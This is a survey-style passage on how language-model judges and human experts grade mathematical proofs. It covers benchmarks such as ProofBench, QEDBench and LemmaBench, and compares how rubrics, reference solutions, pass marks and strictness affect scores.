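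Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which their best model grader had disagreed with the experts. The grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs whose layout matched the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It could also be too harsh. On a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid solution. The grader heavily penalised the abandoned attempt, whereas human graders judge the final argument in such cases.

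### ProofBench: what helps a model judge

Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme each improve a model judge's marks. They took 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025 and collected one proof of each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 435 proofs in all. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, using the marking scheme as a guide rather than a checklist. For 41% of the proofs, two experts gave marks independently, and 87.5% of these pairs were within a point of each other. Most of the proofs were poor, with a mean mark of 2.4 and a median of 1.

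Six models then graded the proofs with different kinds of help. The table gives the average distance between the model's mark and the experts' mark, in points out of 7.

| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
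| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

All six judges were more accurate with a marking scheme than with a reference solution. With neither, they all gave scores that were too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o, mainly on bad proofs. For example, o3 with neither called a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With both, it found that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point.

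A marking scheme cannot make up for a weak judge. With both a reference solution and a marking scheme, GPT-4o's grades were still off by more than two points on average. In Petrov and colleagues' study, o3-mini had the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof, but it gave QwQ's work on the 2025 USAMO 23.8 points out of 42, while the human experts gave it 1.2.

Most judges in the table did worse with a reference solution and a scheme than with the scheme alone, but their instructions also differed. Judges with only a scheme had to follow it exactly, while judges with both were told to treat the scheme as advisory and give equivalent credit for other valid methods. Ma and colleagues also tested three judges with both and strict instructions. The average errors were 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini and 1.27 for o4-mini, within 0.1 of their errors with the scheme alone.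 So a reference solution seems to add little once the judge has a scheme, perhaps because the scheme already contains the solution's main steps.

In the same test, strict instructions lowered all three judges' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average compared with the advisory version. This made Gemini and o4-mini more accurate, because their marks had been too high, and o3 less accurate, because its marks had been about right. Ma and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need firmer guidance. However, strict instructions also made all three judges slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, so they seem to have made the judges harsher without helping them recognise better proofs.

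### Whose scheme the judge uses

The experts and the model judges used the same schemes, which makes the judges look more accurate than they would be with schemes of their own. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme instead of the original, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a scheme by Gemini and 1.20 with one by o3. With the reference solution alone, the error was 1.33, so switching schemes removed more than half of the original scheme's improvement.

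The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgment while marking, which may have drawn their marks closer to a model's.

The average error also depends on which proofs the judge grades. Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a reference, a scheme and advisory instructions, and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93 on ProofBench but only 0.43 on proofs by two much smaller models, because about 70% of those proofs deserved 0 and were easy to mark. Errors of different graders therefore can't be compared directly if they were measured on different collections of proofs.

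### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

Another way to test a grader is to see whether it can pick the best proof from a batch. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025 contests, and experts marked all 464. Each grader then picked the proof it rated highest for each problem, and the table gives the experts' average mark for those proofs.

| Who or what chose the proof | Average expert mark, out of 7 |
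|---|---|
| A binary grader, which answers only "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The human oracle, which always picks the proof with the highest expert mark | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and the best possible choice. A binary grader cannot rank the proofs it accepts or the proofs it rejects, so if it rejects all 16, a nearly complete proof scores the same as a worthless one. Ma and colleagues describe a proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO with one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. The experts and the 0-to-7 grader both gave it 6, but the binary grader rejected it.

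ProofGrader's lead probably comes from more than its finer scale, since it also used marking schemes and took the median of five runs. Graders that used the 0-to-7 scale without any help did significantly worse than those with a marking scheme.

### Matching a proof to the nearest solution

To handle alternative proofs, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected many solutions from an online olympiad forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro group them by their main ideas. To grade a proof, the model finds the group with the most similar approach, breaks its solution into steps and writes a marking scheme for those steps. The scheme therefore depends on the proof's approach, but a proof unlike any of the collected solutions still has no good match.

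They tested this on two sets of proofs that experts had already marked. One set had 90 proofs of problems from the IMO shortlist, the list from which each year's contest problems are chosen. The other had models' proofs of problems from the 2025 IMO and USAMO, but left out most of the proofs marked 0 so that they would not dominate the results.

Without a reference, Gemini could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well, but it almost never gave a mark below 3. On the IMO and USAMO proofs, only 32% of its marks were within a point of the experts'. Giving every proof the most common mark would have put 56% within a point.

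Adding a similar reference solution reduced the average error on this set only slightly, from 2.32 to 2.27 points. Adding a marking scheme based on that solution reduced it to 1.49. The best version, which gave points for proving the same intermediate results as the reference or equivalent ones, had an average error of 1.26. On the shortlist proofs, the reference alone helped more, reducing the error from 1.76 to 1.58, and the scheme reduced it further to 1.26.

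The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging the simple grader's marks over several runs did not consistently make it more accurate. The scheme mainly helped the model distinguish useful partial progress from none. This matters less for a benchmark that reports only the share of complete proofs than for one that adds up points.

### Cheap judges and the pass mark

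A cheap judge may be enough for a benchmark that only records whether each proof passes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested this on IMO-GradingBench, Luong and colleagues' collection of 1,000 marked proofs for 30 problems. The judges saw the problem, the proof, a reference solution and a general description of the four possible marks (0, 1, 6 and 7), but not the collection's marking scheme for each problem. The pass mark was 6.

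The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human graders about whether a proof passed, in a sample of 200 proofs.

| Judge | Agreement | Cost of 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

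The data ruled out GPT-OSS or DeepSeek being more than five percentage points worse than the two expensive models. This also held when Grayzel averaged the cheap judges' results over four runs, which lowered GPT-OSS's score to 85.1%. Grayzel ran the expensive judges only once and only on this sample, so the results don't show which of the leading judges is best. On all 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek did better than GPT-OSS, and Gemma came last. On ProofBench, Gemma was the best of the three.

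The three cheap judges can also vote as a jury. On the 1,000 proofs, a jury that passed a proof only when all three judges accepted it passed 7% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 22% of the correct ones. When a majority was enough, it passed 16% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 9% of the correct ones. At these error rates, a model with half its proofs correct would score about 42% under the unanimous rule and 54% under the majority rule.

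These results do not extend to partial credit, because the judges could not give any mark from 2 to 5. Of the 45 incorrect proofs that the unanimous jury passed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5, so the judges had to round them down to 1 or up to 6. Ma and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters a great deal, but they measured errors on the full scale from 0 to 7, so their finding is compatible with Grayzel's.

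The results also depend on having a reference solution. Grayzel makes no claim about grading without one, and cites another study in which cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the most capable models.

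## What makes one grading standard stricter than another

A stricter grading standard allows fewer flaws in a proof. Strictness depends on several separate choices, so one standard can be stricter about omitted steps and another about small mistakes. Three sets of real grading instructions differ in this way.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested models on Putnam problems and instructed the model judge for proofs to be "extremely strict". INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, wrote *How to Use the Grading Tool* as a guide for human graders. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of proofs written by models, prints the same rules and reports that the judges helped refine them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, wrote a policy for a model that searches proofs for errors.

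| Choice | Hao and colleagues, proofs | INSAIT | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted steps | Any gap fails | Obvious steps may be missing, but heavy algebra may not | A gap counts if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods |
| Theorems cited without proof | Misuse fails; no rule on which theorems are allowed | Allowed if easy to find online | Allowed if well known and their conditions hold |
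| Small, repairable slip | Fails | Costs a point but passes | Typos pass; a wrong calculation counts if it affects later steps |
| Partial progress | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| Unclear writing | Ambiguous statements fail | Graders may leave a tedious proof unmarked | Style does not count |

Neither INSAIT's rules nor Nie and colleagues' policy is stricter overall. A proof that outlines a long but routine calculation without showing the algebra fails under INSAIT's rules but passes under Nie and colleagues' policy. A proof with a small, easily fixed miscalculation passes under INSAIT's rules, but Nie and colleagues count the miscalculation as an error if later steps use the wrong value.

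### Omitted steps and cited theorems

All written proofs leave out some detail. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests each step by trying to expand it into a more detailed argument that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. If the expansion fails, the step may contain a gap or an error.

Philosophers of mathematics also classify gaps by what the author did. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) distinguishes enthymematic gaps, which are steps the author worked out but left out of the text, from untraversed gaps, which are steps the author never checked. Both look the same on the page, so a grader has to guess whether the author could have filled the gap.

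How mathematicians judge a gap in a proof can depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians short proofs with small omissions, such as failing to introduce a variable. The mathematicians generally approved of the proofs when they believed a colleague had presented them in a lecture, but most were more critical of the same text when they believed a student had written it. Under INSAIT's rules, graders treat a model like the student. The models had instructions not to skip steps, so if one calls a step trivial without good reason, graders must assume that it cannot derive the step.

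INSAIT lets models cite any theorem that has a Wikipedia article. This rule is easy to apply to contest problems, but it would exclude many results that research proofs need. It also needs an exception for problems that are themselves well-known theorems, since otherwise a model could cite the statement it has to prove.

Graders can also be wrong about whether a theorem exists. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, the second person to grade a solution sometimes failed it because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. Nie and colleagues found the opposite mistake when they rechecked another team's expert-labelled solutions. The experts had passed a solution that used a nonexistent theorem to get a probability of 1/2, where the official answer is about 1/3.

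### Slips, partial progress and unreadable proofs

Hao and colleagues prompt their judge to fail a proof for "any computational error, no matter how small". They use this prompt for 803 of their 1,051 original problems. The other 248 are calculations, and a second prompt tells the judge to accept minor slips in these as long as the final answer is right and the approach is sound. A model's overall accuracy, such as o3's 51.5% on the original problems, therefore combines results from a very strict standard and a lenient one.

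Under INSAIT's guide, a proof loses one point for a small slip and still counts as correct with 5 points out of 7, so a proof with two small slips can pass. Under a stricter prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the judge must try to repair the proof and mark it incorrect if it needs any specific change.

Graders can also deduct points for the steps that follow a mistake. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO to test graders. They penalized errors in fundamental parts of a proof more heavily, because a gap there usually loses points under several headings of the marking scheme.

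Standards that use the full scale from 0 to 7 also have to assign points to unfinished work. *QED-Nano* (2026) tells its judge to give "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little justification, whereas the completion rule in *AutoFyn Technical Report* gives 0 if the proof depends on such a step. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that coordinators, the officials who mark IMO papers, need a standard answer to how big a gap is and how much credit the paper should get. These decisions can affect a total score. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the automatic verifiers overestimated the system's official score only because of Problems 3 and 6, for which the IMO's graders gave one point each.

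Under INSAIT's guide, a proof can stay unmarked if it is "too long or tedious to grade", such as a solution with dozens of lines of convoluted computation. The problem goes to another judge if the first lacks the necessary knowledge, but not if the proof is too long or tedious.

How a benchmark counts unmarked proofs can change the score. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which graders pass 50, fail 40 and leave 10 unmarked. The model scores 50% if unmarked proofs count as failures and 56% if the benchmark leaves them out. Leaving them out favors models that write proofs graders cannot follow.

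### One proof under four standards

Here is a short proof that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3.

> Since p is odd, write p = 2m + 1. Then p² − 1 = 4m(m + 1). One of m and m + 1 is even, so p² − 1 is a multiple of 8. Since p is not a multiple of 3, either p − 1 or p + 1 is, so their product p² − 1 is a multiple of 3. Therefore p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

The gap is in the last sentence. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24 because 8 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, which the proof does not mention. Without that condition, the inference can fail. For example, 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6, but not of 24.

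| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad scheme | 7 out of 7 | Contestants may use this fact without comment |
| Course rubric: 4 points for the factor 8, 3 for the factor 3, 3 for combining them correctly | 7 out of 10 | The proof does not give the condition for combining the factors |
| Specialist's reading | Accept | The reader fills the gap at once |
| Any flaw fails | Incorrect | The last step lacks a justification |

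The olympiad mark and the specialist's verdict are both easy to defend, because every step of the proof is true and its intended readers know the fact it omits. A marker who deducted a point under INSAIT's rules would still pass the proof.

The course mark is fair if the course is teaching students when they can combine factors in this way, but taking off three points would be hard to justify in a more advanced course. The mathematicians in Davies and colleagues' study often tied their marks to the goals of the course, and one would deduct points for missing easy steps only if the course required those steps. Professors also disagree about how serious a fault is. In Moore's *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored the same seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on most of the proofs.

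The verdict "incorrect" is the hardest to defend. It follows from a rule that fails a proof for any gap, but it wrongly suggests that this proof contains a mistake. Nobody could apply the rule literally, because filling one gap leaves smaller ones. For example, the proof also doesn't explain why one of m and m + 1 is even, and any explanation would itself leave something out. A judge still has to decide which gaps matter, and the instruction to be extremely strict doesn't help with that decision.

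Even strict-sounding prompts can lead to different verdicts on this proof. A judge using the repair prompt described above should pass it, because every step is valid as written. Under another prompt, from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, the judge looks for gaps in justification, including any divisibility claim without intermediate steps. The proof's last sentence makes such a claim, so the verdict depends on whether the judge considers the gap "essential".

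### How the pass mark can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each write one proof for each of ten problems. Model A gets six 7s and four 0s. Model B gets two 7s, seven 5s and one 0.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark, as a share of 7 | 60% | 70% |
| Share of proofs marked 7 | 60% | 20% |
| Share of proofs marked 5 or more | 60% | 90% |

The graders' marks are the same in every row, but the leader changes with the pass mark. The pass marks used in practice differ enough to change the leader. INSAIT counts a proof worth 5 as correct, which would put B ahead by 90% to 60%. Grayzel used a pass mark of 6, which would put A ahead by 60% to 20%.

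The ranking depends on how many points, v, a proof marked 5 is worth. B's score is (14 + 7v)/70, so B leads only when v is greater than 4. On the four-mark scale that Luong and colleagues gave their automatic grader, a judge would have to change each 5 to a 6 or a 1. B's mean would be 80% if every 5 became a 6 and 30% if every 5 became a 1, while A's would stay at 60%.

The mean mark, as a percentage, is the average of the pass rates at each pass mark from 1 to 7. B's pass rate is 90% for pass marks 1 to 5 and 20% for 6 and 7, which averages 70%. So if one model's pass rate is at least as high as another's at every pass mark, no choice of pass mark can reverse their order, and neither can using the mean. Readers can compare pass rates at every pass mark if a benchmark publishes how many proofs received each mark.

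Both rankings of A and B are reasonable. Someone who wants finished proofs should prefer A, but a mathematician willing to repair nearly complete ones may get more from B.

### The case for strict grading

One false step can invalidate the rest of a proof. Nie and colleagues found an example among 200 solutions that experts had labelled step by step. In the problem, a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An ant repeatedly chooses a small rectangle and walks along one of its sides from one corner to the next. The task is to prove that, to get from the bottom left of the large rectangle to the top right, the ant must choose some small rectangle at least twice.

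The solution included the false claim that every cut runs all the way across, so that the small rectangles form parallel strips. If you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half in two with a vertical line, that line stops in the middle of the square, and no point is a corner of three rectangles. The rest of the solution used these strips to count the ant's moves, so it did not prove the result. The experts had labelled every step correct. Nie and colleagues changed the verdict on five of the 42 solutions that had originally passed, including this one, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

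Attempts to prove famous conjectures tend to contain similar mistakes. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis which assume that a property of the zeta function, known to hold where the real part of s is greater than 1, also holds where it is between 1/2 and 1. That assumption invalidates the proof, however careful the rest is.

When correct proofs are rare, a grader that accepts even a small share of incorrect proofs can accept more incorrect proofs than correct ones. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs are correct, and a grader accepts all the correct proofs and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 50 correct ones and 95 incorrect ones, so about two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong. A mathematician would have to read 2.9 accepted proofs, on average, to find a correct one.

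A stricter grader also rejects more correct proofs, and may be no better at telling them from incorrect ones. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge Putnam solutions repeatedly, and varied how many votes against a solution it took to reject it. When they allowed the judge to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions, it caught 38% of the incorrect ones. Raising the limit to 10% increased this to only 46%. The same model caught 70% at the 5% limit when it first listed specific possible errors, then checked whether each was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. A rule that fails a proof for any flaw ignores how serious the flaw is, so a missing remark about common factors gets the same verdict as the false claim about strips.

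### The case for lenient grading

Mathematicians often accept proofs that need repair. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro calls a proof fixable if other experts could correct its mistakes without developing significant new mathematics. One example is Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. Mathematicians long considered the proof hopeless, but many now think its flaws are modest and repairable. Another is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. His papers gave only a sketch, and the groups that worked through it found and fixed gaps and incorrect statements, but mathematicians credit Perelman with the proof.

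Journals are also less strict than one might expect. In a survey that D'Alessandro cites, about half of the mathematics editors said that referees should check some of a paper's arguments in detail but not necessarily all of them. D'Alessandro thinks this is reasonable. At several leading journals, the median time from submission to acceptance was more than a year and a half in 2020, and much stricter checks would slow publication further. Mathematicians also recheck important results when they use them, while errors in unimportant papers do little harm.

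This argument is weaker for benchmarks because most benchmark problems have a known solution, so an expert can fix almost any attempt. D'Alessandro gives the example of a calculus student who half remembers a textbook proof and writes a few confused lines in an exam. Her teacher could easily correct them, but they are not an acceptable proof. D'Alessandro therefore also requires a proof to be correct in outline.

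The same problem arises with the proof about primes. Suppose a model shows only that p² − 1 is a multiple of 4 and of 6, and concludes that it is a multiple of 24. The conclusion is true, and any mathematician could repair the argument by proving that p² − 1 is a multiple of 8. But that step is about half of the problem, so a grader who passed this proof would be giving the model credit for work the grader had done.

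Benchmark proofs also rarely get the later scrutiny that makes leniency safe in research, and even in research it can take a long time. *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, a collection of mathematicians' replies to an essay by Jaffe and Quinn, recounts that Gauss's 1799 proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra relied on an unproved claim about curves. Gauss wrote that nobody had doubted the claim and offered to prove it later. Mathematicians did not fill the gap until 1920. D’Alessandro limits the argument to research, and notes that a proof good enough for a leading journal might not be good enough in a classroom.

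A reasonable compromise is to forgive gaps that a competent reader can fill by routine work and fail proofs with harder gaps. Nie and colleagues' policy does roughly this, and First Proof makes a similar distinction between minor and major revisions. The policy would pass the proof about primes and fail the one about the ant. It would probably also fail Perelman's papers, because filling their gaps took several groups of experts years. Mathematicians were more lenient with Perelman, but experts can't be expected to spend years completing a model's proof for a benchmark.

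## Experiments that change the standard and keep the proofs

Two proof benchmarks usually differ in their problems, graders and standards, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by grading the same proofs more than once, changing the rubric, the wording of the instructions, the judge, or the way the judge reads the proof.

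A lower score under a new standard doesn't make the old score wrong. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes marking students' exam answers under a "baseline" and a "liberal" policy. It treats these as two interpretations of partial credit, neither of which is the true one.

### University proofs under two rubrics

The largest of these experiments is in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026). Five models tried to prove each of 272 problems, reworded from textbooks and doctoral exams in ten subjects. Forty-eight specialists spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The pass mark is 0.9, which means the proof has a small oversight. A mark of 0.75 means it has one contained error.

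Seven model judges then graded the proofs under two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric allows proofs to skip steps that are trivial to a specialist and to use standard graduate theorems. The course rubric limits proofs to the methods of the relevant textbook and penalises advanced theorems used without proof.

One problem concerns a graph with n vertices in which every set of n/2 vertices has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some α > 0. Given sets W₁, …, Wₖ of at least (1 − α)n vertices each, the task is to find a walk along the edges whose ith vertex is in Wᵢ. Let R₁ = W₁, and let Rᵢ₊₁ be the vertices of Wᵢ₊₁ that have a neighbour in Rᵢ. If Rᵢ has at least n/2 vertices, then Rᵢ₊₁ has at least

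(n/2 + αn) + (1 − α)n − n = n/2.

The first set is large enough because α is at most 1/2. So no Rᵢ is empty, and we can start from any vertex of Rₖ and trace the walk backwards.

The assumption about neighbours covers only sets of exactly n/2 vertices, and Rᵢ may be larger, so a careful proof first picks a subset of the right size. A proof that skips this step gets 0.75 under both rubrics, or 0.9 if it shows elsewhere that its author understood the point. The rubrics differ mainly in which tools they allow. The course rubric forbids advanced spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through eigenvalues, while the expert rubric allows it if the proof checks that the theorem it cites applies.

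The two rubrics are therefore almost the same standard for a proof that uses only elementary methods. On another published problem, about permutations, the course rubric is more lenient in places. A proof with an incorrect sign in the final formula can still earn 0.9 under it, while a sign error earns 0.75 under the expert rubric.

### What the change of rubric did

The table shows the share of proofs that three of the judges passed. The course figures follow from each judge's published error rates and the human pass rate.

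| Grader | Expert rubric | Course rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 89% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | about 68% |
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |

Changing the rubric moved each judge's pass rate by one to four percentage points, while changing the judge moved it by 18. All five solvers' average marks fell slightly under the course rubric. Gemini 3.0 Pro's fell from 0.957 to 0.926 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866, so Gemini stayed ahead.

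Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a judge's built-in standard for proofs largely overrides its instructions, but their evidence doesn't establish this. If most proofs deserve the same mark under both rubrics, even a judge that followed both exactly would change few marks. The experts never marked under the course rubric, so nobody knows how far the marks should have fallen.

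The study also reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro graded with the course rubric instead of the expert rubric, its correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67 and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Both comparisons use marks the experts gave under the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric faithfully should agree with them less.

The human marks do not consistently reflect the lenient standard either. The experts often took off 0.5 or more when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the main derivation, although their rubric allowed such theorems in principle. The judges may therefore seem generous partly because they followed the expert rubric more literally than the experts did.

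### Generous judges and weak subjects

The experts' average mark was 0.795. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.830, Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.901. Llama's average was 0.106 higher than the experts' over all subjects and 0.36 higher in combinatorics. The largest inflation in any one subject was 0.30 for Qwen, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The combinatorics figures probably rest on few problems. The study gives pass rates of 72.7%, 27.3% and 9.1%, which match 8/11, 3/11 and 1/11, so the set may have only 11 problems.

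In other subjects, some judges gave lower marks than the experts. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were 0.15 lower on average and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted unstated steps in standard contour integrals, while the judges deducted marks for them.

This matters because the solvers were also uneven across subjects. By the experts' marks, GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.84 overall but 0.72 in discrete mathematics and 0.74 in graph theory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.63 in discrete mathematics and 0.50 in graph theory. It passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 3 of the 19 in graph theory. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 17 of those 19.

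The model judges can't have caused these drops, since people graded the proofs. But the judges could hide part of them. Combinatorics was also a weak subject for the solvers, and Llama and Qwen inflated marks most there. A benchmark that relied on either judge would show smaller differences between subjects than the experts found, as well as a higher average.

### Lemmas from new papers

*LemmaBench* tests language models on research mathematics with lemmas, the smaller results that a paper proves on the way to its main theorems. A program finds the lemmas in a week's new papers. A model then reads everything in the paper before each lemma and adds the definitions and assumptions that the statement needs.

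The full statement of one lemma is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", which can't be proved without definitions. The model has to add that F is a function on the positive numbers, that "reciprocal" means F(x) = F(1/x), that G(t) = F(eᵗ), and that H(t) = G(t) + 1. The proof then takes one line: G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), so G is even, and adding 1 to an even function leaves it even.

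A model also checks which statements are now self-contained. In the first batch, mathematicians agreed with about 90% of GPT-5's classifications, so perhaps one problem in ten was still not self-contained. Since February 2026, the benchmark has left out lemmas with a citation, because these are usually known results.

The February batch started with 100 papers and 677 lemmas, and 358 of the lemmas passed the filters. GPT-5 was the best prover and the strictest judge. It accepted 106 of its own 358 proofs, or 29.6%. The April batch had 120 lemmas. Three models wrote the proofs, and the same three judged every proof.

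| Proofs by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 51.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 40.9% | 51.8% |

The same GPT-5.5 proofs score 41% or 66% depending on the judge. GPT-5.5 scores highest under two judges, but Gemini 3.1 scores highest when it is the judge. Its lead there is only four lemmas out of 120, which is weak evidence of a real reversal. The percentages for DeepSeek-R1 exclude ten lemmas for which it produced no readable proof. Counting those as failures would lower its best score from 51.8% to 47.5%.

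*LemmaBench* plots the best model's score over time. According to the most critical judge, it rose from 12.3% in August 2025 to 29.6% in February and 40.8% in April. Models surely improved, but the lemmas, the filters and eventually the judge also changed. The 11-point rise from February to April is less than half the 25-point spread between judges on GPT-5.5's April proofs.

Experts have checked only the first batch. They read 44 of the proofs that the models had accepted, between 10 and 20 for each model, and confirmed 83% of GPT-5's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These samples are small. If 12 out of 15 proofs are correct, the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. Because the check covered only accepted proofs, it gives no estimate of how many correct proofs the judges rejected, so it can't show whether a critical or a generous judge comes closer to the true score.

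### Whole proofs and single steps

The judge can give one verdict on the whole proof. Because the provers write their proofs in numbered steps, it can instead mark each step true or false and accept the proof only if every step is true.

| Proofs and judge | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, judged by GPT-5 (February, 358 lemmas) | 106 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5, judged by GPT-5.5 (April, 120 lemmas) | 49 | 25 |
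| Gemini 3.1, judged by GPT-5.5 (April, 120 lemmas) | 37 | 10 |

Judging proofs by their steps halved the number accepted from the GPT models and cut the number accepted from Gemini by nearly three quarters. The models' ranking stayed the same, but GPT-5.5 went from solving about a third more lemmas than Gemini to solving two and a half times as many.

Part of this drop arises because a judge's errors accumulate over the steps of a proof. If the judge wrongly rejects each correct step with independent probability e, a correct seven-step proof passes with probability (1 − e)⁷. An error rate of about 9% per step would fail half of these proofs.

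The judges' results also differed widely when they graded proofs step by step. In February, GPT-5 accepted 55 of its own proofs and 12 of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 67 of GPT-5's proofs and 57 of its own, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 125 of GPT-5's and 104 of Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5 came first with every judge, but its lead ranged from 10 to 43 lemmas.

For example, one proof rejected under the rule contains a false claim that it never uses. The lemma concerns symmetries of two spaces, and the proof needs a set V of points close to a given point y. The proof also states that any two points of V are close to each other. This is false in general. On the number line, −0.9 and 0.9 are both within 1 of 0, but they are 1.8 apart. Deleting the claim would leave a complete argument.

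Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted all seven steps. GPT-5 judged the main argument correct and the claim "not used later", but failed the step, and therefore the proof. It had assessed the mathematics correctly, but rejected the proof because the grading procedure gives a harmless aside the same weight as a broken central step.

### Five prompts for one grader

*QED-Nano* describes a small model trained to write olympiad proofs. The training needed a cheap automatic grader, so the paper compares five grading prompts, all with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 contest problems.

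| Prompt | Main instruction | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OPC, from *The Open Proof Corpus* | Follow the marking scheme exactly, punish skipped steps and watch for bluffing | 1.57 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme and give a mark | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | Treat the scheme as advice and give equal credit to other valid methods | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Report every flaw; where there is a gap, assume the step is true and check the rest | 1.36 |
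| ProofBench Strict | Follow the scheme and penalise omitted steps | 1.21 |

The strict version of the ProofBench prompt did best, although it shares most of its text with the flexible version. It makes the scheme binding and removes the protection for proofs that reorder steps, but still tells the judge to credit equivalent steps in a different valid method. Changing these few sentences cut the error from 1.43 to 1.21. A harsh tone doesn't explain the result, since the OPC prompt tells the judge to be "very careful and strict" and did no better than the simple prompt.

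To calculate the error in this table, the team subtracts a grader's average mark on each problem from each of its marks, does the same for the human marks, and compares the results. Suppose people give four proofs of one problem 7, 4, 3 and 2. The average is 4, so the differences are 3, 0, −1 and −2. A grader that gives the same proofs 5, 2, 1 and 0 has the same differences, so its error is zero even though it marks every proof two points lower.

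This measure suits the training, which rewards an attempt for being better than other attempts at the same problem. It is much less useful for a benchmark score, which would be seriously distorted if a grader took two points off every proof. The table shows which prompt comes closest to a person in separating good proofs from bad ones, but not which prompt gives the lowest marks or how much a model's score would change. In the example, a grader that gave all four proofs the same mark would have an error of only 1.5. Without a similar baseline for the 438 solutions, it's hard to say how good an error of 1.21 is.

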